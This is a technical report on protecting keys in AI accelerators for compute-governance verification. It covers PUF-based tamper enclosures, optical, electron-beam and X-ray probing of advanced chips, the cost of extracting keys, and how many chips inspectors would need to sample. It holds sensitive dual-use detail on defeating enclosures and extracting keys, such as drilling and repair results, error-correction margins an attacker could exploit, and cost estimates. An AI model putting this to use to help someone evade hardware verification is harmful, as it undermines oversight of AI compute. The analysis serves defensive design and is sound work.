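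The coating covers only the top of the chip, so an attacker can measure from the back without touching it. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) add that the design does not address attacks on a running chip, and that protecting a whole circuit board this way would require a custom coating on every chip. They also warn that if a coating PUF measures capacitance with an oscillator, the oscillator's frequency depends on the secret value, and an attacker may be able to detect that frequency from outside.

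Enclosures protect the whole board. Older ones, such as those around IBM's cryptographic modules, wrap the board in a fine conductive mesh and monitor the mesh's resistance. If a track breaks, the module erases its keys. The monitoring needs battery power from the factory onwards, and the keys are lost if the battery runs out. Makers typically ship these modules in insulated boxes with gel packs, because extreme temperatures can set off the alarm.

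An enclosure PUF derives the key from the mesh itself. If an intruder damages the mesh while the power is off, the device should no longer be able to regenerate the key, so it doesn't need a battery. Immler and colleagues described such an envelope in 2018. They later described a cover made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology and measured 115 samples of it.

The cover is 14 centimetres square. It has two layers of 16 copper tracks each, 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart. Each track in one layer crosses each track in the other many times, forming 256 capacitors of about 50 picofarads each. Manufacturing variations make their capacitances slightly unequal. The circuit compares neighbouring capacitors, which yields 128 differences with a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the capacitance of each capacitor. It sorts each difference into one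 of 40 intervals. Each difference contributes 3.46 bits of min-entropy, for a total of about 443 bits.

### From enrolment to monitoring

At enrolment, the manufacturer checks that the mesh has no breaks or short circuits. The device then derives the key for the first time, encrypts its secrets with it, and stores them in ordinary memory. The helper data records how far each difference lies from the middle of its interval. At every later start, the device does the following:

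1. It tests the tracks for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 differences. One pass takes about 38 milliseconds, and the prototype averages ten passes to reduce noise, which takes 384 milliseconds.
3. It subtracts the average of each group of differences to cancel much of the drift from temperature, applies the helper data, and corrects the remaining errors.
4. It derives the key and decrypts its secrets.
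5. It switches to active monitoring, with the first measurement as a reference. It erases the decrypted secrets if a difference moves too far from its reference or changes too quickly. It does the same if the full capacitance at any crossing deviates from the average by more than about 15 per cent.

The last step is necessary because damaging the mesh does not by itself erase a key the device has already derived. Immler and colleagues left the error-correcting code for later work, so their drilling tests measured changes in the PUF's values without running a complete key generator.

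### The smallest hole

Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes of 0.3 millimetres, which matches the requirements for payment hardware. Such a hole is too narrow for many tools, and a drill that thin reaches at most about 4.5 millimetres, while the board lies 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface. The table shows four of their tests, with the loss of min-entropy calculated at 3.46 bits per changed value.

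| Hole | Repair | Values changed, of 128 | Min-entropy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of a track | None | 127 | 439 bits |
| 0.3 mm, near the middle of a track | None | 47 | 163 bits |
| 5 mm | Cut tracks rejoined with copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm | Cut tracks rejoined | 8 | 28 bits |

The smallest intrusion detected in testing was 0.3 millimetres, and it was still detected after repair. The tracks are spaced closely enough that a 0.2-millimetre hole would cut at least one, but a 0.1-millimetre hole could miss them all.

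An unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole always changes at least 23 values, which removes about 80 bits. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. Bitcoin-mining hardware computes about 200 trillion hashes a second, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If testing a candidate key took only one hash, 10,000 such machines could search all 80-bit possibilities in about a week, and a single machine could search all 62-bit possibilities in about six and a half hours. A real test would take longer because it includes error correction and decryption. The attacker would also have to read the undamaged values from the circuit inside.

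In all these tests, the full-capacitance check would also have raised an alarm. However, an attacker may be able to disable the alarm circuit, which would not restore lost key bits. Immler and colleagues suggest making the key depend on the full capacitance too.

Repairing the 5-millimetre hole was easier than it would be in a real attack, because the researchers had opened the target chip in advance, left out the heat sink, and rejoined one layer of tracks from the inside before fitting the cover. However, they lacked the tools to try patching a hole with a piece of another cover. They thought removing the whole cover would be impractical because glue, screws and resin would hold it in place, but they did not test this on a finished unit.

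### Error correction can undo the damage

The conflict between reliability and tamper evidence applies to enclosures too. Immler and colleagues expected temperature changes to push at most about three to five values into the wrong interval. If the error-correcting code corrects five values and a repaired hole changes eight, the attacker has to guess only three, which takes around 1,300 attempts. The attacker would also choose to drill at the temperature of enrolment, so that the code's full capacity is available to correct errors caused by the hole.

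Ordinary warming may alter as many values as a carefully repaired hole, or more. In the group of values that Immler and colleagues presented as representative, drift stayed below 1.7 femtofarads after compensation. But *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports changes of up to 20 femtofarads at 60 °C in data from the covers, with most within 9. An interval is about 6.6 femtofarads wide, so a value in the middle leaves it after a change of 3.3.

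Garb and colleagues use a wiretap code, which mixes extra random bits with the key during enrolment. An intact device has only noise to correct, so it can recover both the random bits and the key. Drilling through the cover damages too many values for an attacker to work out the random bits, so they still hide the key. In simulations, a 306-bit secret gave 100 bits of security against such an attacker.

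A 128-bit key would need a larger mesh. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* calculates that at least 459 values are needed in a practical scenario with eight intervals per value, and that 1,400 are enough if the attack destroys 18 per cent of them, the share that a single unrepaired hole destroys in the 128-value cover. Doubling the number of tracks in each layer would give 512 values. But on a cover of the same size, each capacitor would have a quarter of the overlaps and half the random variation, so each value would yield about one bit less.

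### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

An enclosure PUF would make many attacks on a running chip harder. Freezing a chip with its key in place requires access to the core power supply, and optical probing requires access to the silicon. Both would be inside the mesh. Even so, in *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list several limits in their proposal for hardware that can prove how an AI accelerator is used.

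They warn that deriving a PUF key might take seconds, too slow to respond to some attacks, and recommend adding active sensors that respond within about a millisecond. The cover starts up in under half a second, faster than they feared, but a full monitoring pass still takes 38 milliseconds. Immler and colleagues estimate that measuring all the tracks of one layer in parallel would reduce this to under 5 milliseconds.

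After the device derives the key, the key travels over buses and sits in registers, where an attacker could read it with a needle or laser. A strong PUF could supply many different keys, but this doesn't help when the device needs the same key each time it decrypts stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those buses and registers without first destroying the PUF, a protection that an SRAM PUF cannot provide.

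They also consider using the PUF to disable a chip after tampering, by encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run. A single employee could defeat this protection on every device by leaking the firmware. This matters less for attestation, where the aim is to destroy a signing key that exists in only one device.

Heat is a harder problem, because NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. The mesh could go between the chip and its cooler only if it were very thin and conducted heat well. Immler and colleagues' cover contains about 0.13 millimetres of plastic and adhesive. Assuming a typical thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin and a chip area of 16 square centimetres, pushing 1,200 watts through it would take a temperature difference of nearly 500 degrees.

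The mesh therefore has to go outside the cooler, and the coolant has to cross it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest using metallised foam to block any straight path inside and radio signals to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the boundary, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

An "anti-tamper radio" could also monitor the whole space inside an enclosure, because an intruding object changes how radio waves travel. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype they cite had used only metallic probes. The 2022 proposal for the technique assumed that attackers could not predict how their intrusion would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions that assumption, because a determined attacker might build or simulate a replica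 of the enclosure and practise on it.

Sealed enclosures also complicate maintenance, because operators could not open one to replace a failed part, and a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail. O'Gara and colleagues, including Immler, also worry about false alarms. Designers of PUF enclosures aim for one key failure in a million or a billion starts. If 100,000 accelerators each started once a day, a key would fail about every ten days at the first rate and about every 27 years at the second. One failure in a million starts would be tolerable if the accelerator then tried again, but not if the failure destroyed it.

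Commercial work on accelerator enclosures has begun. Cankaya and colleagues mention "tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators" as one option for verification and cite the website of the company TamperSec (Happel, 2026). In a recruitment notice for TamperSec, jonathan h writes that its enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it goes far beyond the published drilling tests, in which the smallest hole was 0.3 millimetres wide.

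Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the four cryptographic modules on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices, although someone broke an older IBM model. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures for these modules, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

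## Whether results from older chips carry over to AI accelerators

The chips from which researchers have read keys with lasers and ion beams were made with much older processes than the AI accelerators now in use. The antifuse readout was done on a 40 nm chip, the voltage-freezing attack on a 28 nm chip, and the laser readout of a complete key on a 20 nm chip with unusually large memory cells. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (November 2026) describes a physical attack that combines photon emission with laser-induced faults, but it again targets the RP2350 microcontroller. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made on TSMC's 4 nm process and Rubin on a 3 nm one, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

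Smaller transistors hinder attacks that must single out one memory cell or register, but they matter much less for attacks that alter helper data, disturb the supply voltage or measure a whole circuit's activity. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, describe touching a needle to the bare silicon on the back of a chip and recording its voltage. About 10,000 recordings revealed the key of an unprotected encryption circuit. The rest of a large accelerator would add noise to such a measurement, but its smaller transistors would not prevent it.

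### How small a spot a laser can resolve

Diffraction stops any lens from focusing light to a point. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), an engineering magazine, uses Rayleigh's criterion, by which a microscope can separate two points if they are at least this far apart:

*d* = 0.61 *λ* / NA

Here *λ* is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The NA of a lens in air cannot exceed 1. With 1.3-micrometre light and a good air lens (NA 0.86), *d* is about 920 nm.

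A solid immersion lens resolves finer detail. It is a small dome, often of silicon, that sits directly on the back of the chip, so the light doesn't cross an air gap. The NA is then limited by silicon's refractive index, about 3.5. At an NA of 3.3, *d* is 0.61 × 1,300 / 3.3, or 240 nm. The magazine cites a reported resolution of 210 nm for this kind of setup, and 170 nm for 1,064 nm light with a gallium arsenide lens.

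The table compares 240 nm with the sizes of structures an attacker might want to read. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) gives the height of a 28 nm logic gate, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives the measured height at 5 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives the newer SRAM areas. TSMC's 4 nm process is a refinement of its 5 nm one. The size listed for a memory cell is the side of a square with the same area as the cell.

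| Structure | Size | Multiple of 240 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed key cell in the 20 nm FPGA | 2,950 nm | 12 |
| Logic gate, 28 nm process | 800 nm | 3.3 |
| Dense SRAM cell, 28 nm process | about 360 nm | 1.5 |
| Logic gate, 5 nm process | 210 nm | 0.88 |
| Dense SRAM cell, 5 nm and 3 nm processes | 145 nm | 0.60 |
| Dense SRAM cell, 2 nm process | 132 nm | 0.55 |

A spot 240 nm across covers about two SRAM cells on the 5 nm process, or about six logic transistors. Thermal laser stimulation needs finer detail, because the attacker has to see which transistors within a cell respond to the heat. Infrared lasers therefore seem unable to read an SRAM PUF made from the densest cells of a current process. Researchers have read a cell on a 20 nm process this way, but it had about 400 times the area of a dense cell at 5 nm.

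Laser probing can resolve smaller features at shorter wavelengths. Eiles and Pardy at Intel reached a resolution of 110 nm with yellow light (*Visible Laser Probing (VLP) with GaP Solid Immersion Lens*, 2016). Silicon absorbs visible light strongly, so the engineer has to thin the chip to less than 5 micrometres, which a 2023 industry roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis calls highly challenging and risky. An attacker who relies on photon emission cannot choose the wavelength. The same roadmap puts the resolution limit for photon emission at about 240 nm and adds that lower supply voltages shift the light further into the infrared.

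### Reading a register through a blurred spot

To read a key bit, an attacker only needs to tell whether a register holds a 0 or a 1, without resolving each of its dozens of transistors. This is difficult because the reflected light mixes the signals of everything under the beam, an effect called crosstalk. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024) shows that crosstalk already occurs on a 16 nm chip, even with an immersion lens.

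Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods*, separated the signals on a 7 nm chip with software. The group, which included engineers from AMD, probed a logic cell with more than 40 transistors in an area of 670 by 480 nm, using a spot about 190 nm wide. They worked in two stages:

1. They simulated the mixed signal that the beam should pick up at every point along the cell, and compared the simulations with real measurements. The best match gave the beam's position, to within 10 nm in favourable places and 34 nm in an unfavourable one.
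2. They simulated the neighbours' share of the signal and subtracted it, which left the signal of the one circuit node they wanted.

The correlation between the recovered signal and the expected one was 97 per cent for the largest node and 59 per cent for the smallest, which was about 10 nm across.

The method requires the chip's layout, the expected activity of the neighbouring circuits and an average over millions of repetitions, all of which AMD's engineers had. An attacker would first have to reverse-engineer the layout, which adds to *F*, the cost of the first chip. Not knowing the key may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the attacker could simulate both values of a bit and see which fits the measurement better. Ravikumar and colleagues used their method to find a manufacturing fault and did not try to recover unknown data.

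*Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a slide deck by NVIDIA's vice president of silicon engineering, Chambers, shows an "advanced node GPU" imaged through an immersion lens with an NA of 3.3 and describes laser probing at 1,064 nm as "still very useful". The slides do not identify the GPU, and NVIDIA's engineers can consult its design files and run any test they like on it. Still, the slides show that an advanced process does not by itself prevent optical probing.

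### Why the secret may sit in larger features

A process name such as "4 nm" describes the densest logic on the chip, but the fuse array may be much coarser. Programming an antifuse takes 6 volts or more, which would destroy ordinary logic transistors that run at less than 1 volt, so the circuits that handle this voltage need thicker insulators and more space. An eFuse needs a transistor wide enough to carry its programming current. Designers also gain almost nothing by shrinking a few thousand bits on a die of several hundred square millimetres, and they may prefer large cells for reliability. Krachenfels and colleagues explained the large cells in the 20 nm FPGA this way.

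The registers that receive the key, by contrast, usually shrink with the surrounding logic, because designers build them from the same library of cells. On a new chip, the fuse array could therefore be easier to read with the power off than the registers are with the power on. Knowing the size of the fuse cells in Hopper or Blackwell would answer much of this question, but the published security analyses of the H100 give neither the size nor the type of fuse, so an evaluator should ask the manufacturer for both.

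The ion-beam readout that worked at 40 nm might not work on smaller contacts, but failure analysts have other ways to test whether a contact conducts. Chambers' slides show an SRAM that NVIDIA's engineers exposed from the back and scanned with a conducting tip, which measures the current through each contact it touches. The same technique might read antifuses on a current process, since only programmed ones conduct, though this is an inference from how the cell works.

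### Finding the key on a locked chip

Researchers who attack microcontrollers can run their own code on them, which makes the right registers much easier to find. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* describes how an earlier team located individual register bits on three small Arm processors. The team ran a loop around one instruction to keep the bits switching and watched which spots glowed. The glow only narrows the search, so the attacker still has to scan each area with a laser and read the registers back to learn where the laser can change a chosen bit.

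On an H100, the security processor accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so the attacker cannot write a loop that switches a chosen bit. The attacker also has to search far more circuitry, since a Hopper chip has 80 billion transistors, according to an NVIDIA article about its failure-analysis laboratory. An outsider would instead have to compare several chips, exploit a firmware flaw or find test circuits that still work.

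An insider could skip most of that. The same restrictions hinder engineers who diagnose faulty chips. In November 2025, a meeting of failure analysts debated how to switch off secure firmware for this purpose, including by "controlled override paths" (summarised in *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group*, Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026). Such a path would help anyone who learned how to use it, not only the manufacturer's laboratory.

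### Power wiring on the back

Backside power delivery is a bigger change for optical attacks than any single step in transistor size. In a conventional chip, power and signal wires share the front. With backside power, the manufacturer bonds the front of the wafer to a carrier, grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors, and builds the power wiring there. This shortens the power path to each transistor and frees space on the front, but it also puts metal where an attacker would otherwise look through bare silicon. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the metal blocks infrared light and makes a focused ion beam harder to use.

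Engineers expect to lose their main debugging tools on such chips. According to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), laser voltage probing and photon emission "will no longer work" on them.

Intel already ships chips with backside power on its 18A process, while TSMC was still targeting 2026 for its version, A16, as of mid-November (Sean, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, 2026). Judging by the title of its VLSI Symposium paper (2026), TSMC intends A16 for AI and high-performance computing. A16 is TSMC's first process with backside power, so Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin do not have it.

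NVIDIA's first GPU with backside power may be Feynman, planned for 2028. *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* (heise online) cites a Taiwanese press report that NVIDIA was considering TSMC's A16 process for it, and the roadmap in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Wccftech) still marks the process with a question mark. Even if the reports are right, the GPUs that companies have already bought will remain open to optical access from the back.

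Backside power wiring protects a chip only while it is running. An attacker who wants to read fuses with the power off doesn't need the wiring and can strip it away.

### Electron beams and X-rays

Chipmakers must be able to debug their chips to sell them, so they are developing ways round the metal. The most important for key extraction is electron-beam probing. Like the ion-beam readout of antifuses, it relies on voltage contrast, but it works on a running chip and can follow a signal or map which transistors are on. An electron beam is also far narrower than a laser spot. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (2020) describes a tool built at Intel that could resolve single contacts and the thin fins of modern transistors. Intel used it to image logic states and analyse an SRAM array.

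Electron beams could also remove much of the protection that small transistors give today's accelerators. Asadizanjani (2024), in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, puts the technique's resolution at 20 times that of optical probing and warns that an attacker could extract data from chips below 7 nm in less than a few days. The article supports this warning with results from failure analysis but does not report the theft of a key.

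The technique is hard to use in practice because the chip has to run inside a vacuum chamber, connected to its test equipment and cooled without air, and the beam needs a clear line of sight. On a chip with backside power, an engineer working from the front has to cut small holes through more than ten layers of metal without breaking a wire that the test depends on. Working from the back gives enough resolution to see the state of individual transistors, but Chambers expects it to be even harder because the power wiring is in the way. An attacker might find cooling easier than NVIDIA's engineers do, since a GPU running only its start-up code should produce far less heat than one at full load.

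Manufacturers have made progress in locating faults in chips with backside power. In 2025, Senger, Posada and colleagues announced in *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* that Intel had a working process for this. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), a poster from TSMC and the microscope maker Thermo Fisher, describes electron-beam probing of an A16 device.

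X-rays pass through the metal. In 2022, researchers at NVIDIA and the X-ray company Sigray proposed using them because of backside power, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*. A focused beam deposits charge in the transistors it hits and slows them down. An engineer moves the beam across the chip while a test runs and notes where the result changes.

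*X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors*, presented at the ISTFA failure-analysis conference in October 2026, describes using the method on an advanced chip with backside power. A beam about 1.6 micrometres wide, moved in steps as small as 0.25 micrometres, traced a defect to specific cells in a scan chain. The beam could also disturb a working die through a realistic stack of other dies, although this took longer.

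This technique changes circuits rather than reading them, so it cannot extract a key directly. An attacker might use it to find the key registers, or to cause faults as others do with lasers. According to Chambers, most of the X-ray damage persists, so a long search may slow the chip, which could reveal the attack.

### Wires between dies

Large accelerators now consist of several dies in one package. Each Blackwell GPU has two, both about as big as a manufacturer can print, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node*. Wires between dies are longer than those within a die and need bigger transistors to drive them, which gives an attacker a larger target.

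Deric, Mitard and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*. They used the VU9P, an AMD/Xilinx FPGA with three 16 nm dies on a 65 nm silicon base (an interposer). Neighbouring dies are connected by 17,280 wires. The team used a 1.3-micrometre laser and ordinary air lenses, and sent a 100 MHz test signal through 32 internal registers and 24 of the drivers for these wires.

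The drivers appeared much larger than the registers on the laser map. Once the team knew what drivers looked like, it could recognise them in a plain image of the chip. The drivers' signals were also clearer. Averaging 100 measurements instead of 5 raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 11 to 34 for a driver, but only from 9.5 to 12 for a register. The team needed a couple of hours to find its targets on an unfamiliar chip.

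The result for internal registers is weaker than it looks. Each spot on the map was two registers blurred together. This did not matter in the test because both carried the same signal, but two neighbouring bits of a real key would often differ. The team also programmed oscillators into the FPGA as landmarks, which nobody can do on a GPU.

Deric and colleagues then checked whether the chip could detect the laser by comparing the delay of a probed wire with that of a distant one. At full power, the laser's heat lengthened the delay by 0.8 picoseconds, too little to distinguish reliably from ordinary temperature changes, and an attacker could shrink the effect by lowering the power. They recommend masking instead, in which the sending die combines the data with fresh random bits and sends both the result and the random bits. Like other masking, this would not stop an attacker who froze the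 chip and read both.

In a multi-die accelerator, an identity key should never leave the die that stores it, and any secret crossing between dies needs encryption or at least masking. Stacking dies, as NVIDIA plans for Feynman, may favour the defender. Dies in the middle of a stack are hidden from a laser, so a designer could put the root of trust there.

### What researchers have shown on which chips

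| Finding | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer can image and probe an advanced GPU with a laser | On a GPU (Chambers) |
| Software can separate signals within one laser spot, given the layout | On a 7 nm AMD chip (Ravikumar and colleagues) |
| X-rays can locate a chosen circuit under backside power | On a chip at least as advanced as current accelerators (the ISTFA 2026 paper) |
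| A laser can read known test signals between dies | On a 16 nm FPGA (Deric and colleagues) |
| A laser can read an unknown key from an accelerator's registers | Inferred from older FPGAs |
| An attacker can read an accelerator's fuses with the power off | Inferred from a 40 nm microcontroller |

The findings on advanced chips come from people who had the design files and were looking for faults, while the findings about secrets come from older or simpler chips. No one extracted a GPU's fused identity key in any of these studies. This is weak evidence that the key is safe, since a government or criminal group that succeeded would have no reason to publish, and a manufacturer that tested its own product might keep the result to itself.

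The cost of an attack on an accelerator is just as uncertain. Existing estimates of *F* and *c* come from chips that researchers could buy cheaply, program freely and destroy by the dozen. A manufacturer could replace these estimates with measurements by giving an independent laboratory a few accelerators fused with test keys and publishing how many chips and weeks the laboratory needed to recover a key.

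## Designing an AI verification scheme that expects some keys to be stolen

Some keys in a large fleet of AI accelerators will probably leak, so a verification scheme has to keep working after they do. The damage from one leak depends on what the key is used to sign or decrypt and on how soon the verifier notices. Attestation keys have leaked without anyone opening a chip, as in the TEE.fail attack of 2025, so the scheme would still need to tolerate leaks even with better physical protection.

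### Where the proposals rely on a chip's secret

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "flexHEG", a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a simpler guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and signs claims about the chip's work with a private key. A verifier can combine claims from many devices into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. The enclosure wipes the key if someone breaks into it.

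Someone who steals one of these keys can sign false workload reports for one chip. If the total covers 10,000 equal chips, this hides at most 0.01 per cent of the computation. The false reports also have to agree with the records of any chips that exchanged data with that chip.

A leak can do more harm when the key protects communication. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a protocol for encrypted links within a cluster. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key and sends it to the chips that will receive its data, encrypted with their public keys. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. A thief with one recipient's private key can therefore recover the session key of every chip that sends to that recipient, read those chips' traffic and forge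 messages from them. In a group of 72 chips that all exchange data, one stolen private key exposes the session keys of the other 71.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past messages with their own private keys. This would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping. A thief who recorded the traffic before stealing the key could also decrypt it later. Using a temporary key pair for each session and then deleting it, as web browsers do, would protect past traffic.

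A stolen identity could also admit a device that is not an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list "bridge devices", which secretly join separate clusters, among the likely attacks. A bridge using a declared chip's stolen identity could pass data to undeclared chips and defeat a limit on cluster size.

Petrie and colleagues also propose encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. One stolen key may be enough to leak the whole model, and cancelling the key afterwards would not undo the leak.

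*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a location check in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with its key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the challenge is sent has come from at most 100 kilometres away by fibre, or 150 by radio. An attacker can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

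This check locates the key, which may not be in the chip. An owner who copies the key to a small computer near the server can move the accelerator anywhere and still pass the check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue for this method.

Some keys outside the chip are even more valuable. A thief with the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could create any number of false identities. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that run only with a valid licence, and a thief with the licensing authority's key could issue licences for all of them. A scheme has to protect both keys, even though opening an accelerator doesn't reveal either one.

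### Which attackers a scheme has to deter

Ansari classifies attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups could also measure power consumption or disturb the supply voltage of selected chips. States have laboratories that can rewire circuits with an ion beam or reverse-engineer a whole design. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

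Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect not to be caught, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary. It would probably tell only a few trusted employees about the cheating, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state that has signed a treaty is also covert while it pretends to comply, and might assign hundreds of specialists to the deception. A state that openly abandoned the treaty could put thousands of experts to work on the chips it holds.

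Hardware needs less protection against adversaries that want to avoid detection. Verifying how chips have been used only requires that tampering leave traces, because an adversary that breaks the rules openly has already revealed itself. Restricting how chips will be used takes more protection, because the hardware has to disable itself before an attacker gets past its defences. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device, which is a bigger problem for enforcement than for verification.

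Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident instead of aiming for absolute security. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Petrie and Aarne likewise argue that verification only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors. Their example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one because the treaty has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

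### What a stolen key costs

The only published costs for reading fuses with an ion beam are for the 40 nm RP2350, and the rental price has risen since Zonenberg and colleagues made their estimate. Since November 2025, the University of Washington has charged non-academic users $286 an hour for its ion-beam instrument and $175 an hour for staff time. Five hours with staff assistance cost $2,305. Two days of a skilled engineer's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, add $2,400, so each additional key costs about $4,700.

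The first key would cost about $26,000, because it would also require two weeks of development ($12,000 at the same wage) and 20 assisted hours on the instrument ($9,220). A hundred keys would cost about $490,000, or $4,900 each. If one reading in five failed, the cost of each further successful reading would rise to about $5,900.

No comparable figure exists for an AI accelerator, but any method that destroys the chip costs at least the price of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that NVIDIA plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, nearly 12 times the cost of reading a key at 40 nm. If the laboratory work on a Rubin cost ten times as much as on the RP2350, each key would cost about $102,000 including the destroyed chip, and a hundred would cost about $10 million. Morgan Stanley also estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $7.8 million,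 so an owner who could afford 10,000 GPUs in such racks, at about $1.1 billion, could also afford the hundred keys.

Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for states, to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. The 40 nm figures do not support this. Extracting 5,000 keys would cost about $24 million and take up to 10,000 working days, or about 40 people working for a year, with three ion-beam instruments running almost continuously. A state could manage that if accelerators were as easy to read as the RP2350, but nobody has shown that they are. Keeping the project secret would be harder because dozens of people would know about it. The attack would also destroy 5,000 accelerators worth $275 million.

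### Whether the chip survives the theft

Suppose the owner of 10,000 declared accelerators wants to use some of them for forbidden work. If the owner can read a chip's key without destroying the chip, the chip can do the forbidden work while an ordinary computer uses the copied key to report something harmless. If reading the key destroys the chip, the owner loses an accelerator and gains no hidden computing power, because the owner can use the copied key only to fake reports from a chip that no longer works.

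A key taken from a destroyed chip can still decrypt weights or recorded traffic, or give a false identity to a bridge or a smuggled accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any that stop sending it. A thief with the key can conceal the chip's loss for a while by continuing to send the signal, but cannot produce the chip for an inspector.

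Semi-invasive attacks may avoid this loss. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, laser pulses at either of two neighbouring spots on an RP2350 switched on a debugging interface that the chip's antifuses were supposed to disable. The chip survived and the access lasted. The study also found a way round the locks that software sets on the antifuse memory, so any secret that depends on those locks is affected too. However, the experiment located the two spots on only one chip, so it does not show how often a chip survives the attack.

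A surviving chip may still bear traces, because removing the cooler and thinning the silicon are hard to reverse perfectly.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 declared accelerators are missing or altered, and inspectors physically check 300 chosen at random. The first chip they check is sound with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is, the second is sound with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. Multiplying all 300 fractions gives the probability that every chip checked is sound, which is 0.047. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing or altered chip.

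| Missing or altered, of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 14 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The chance of finding a bad chip depends on the share of chips that are bad and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Three hundred checks would work about as well on a fleet of 100,000 with 1,000 bad chips as on a smaller fleet with the same share. This favours the verifier when the forbidden activity needs a lot of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. If an owner altered 2,000 of 10,000 chips, checking 14 would probably reveal it. Inspection is much less likely to detect the theft of one or two keys to decrypt a model.

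These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they check. If they recognise only half, 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of catching an owner with 100 altered chips, and if they recognise one in ten, about 26 per cent. Inspectors should take some of their sample to a laboratory, because the owner can practise on spare chips until the traces are hard to see. Ten independent rounds of 300 checks would raise the chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips from 26 to 95 per cent, if the chips remain in the fleet and their traces remain visible.

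Inspectors also have to choose individual chips rather than whole racks. Ten thousand GPUs fill about 139 racks of 72. If the owner kept all 100 altered chips in two racks, inspectors who checked every chip in four randomly chosen racks would examine 288 chips but have only a 6 per cent chance of including either of those two racks. Inspectors have to keep their selection secret until it is too late for the owner to swap chips.

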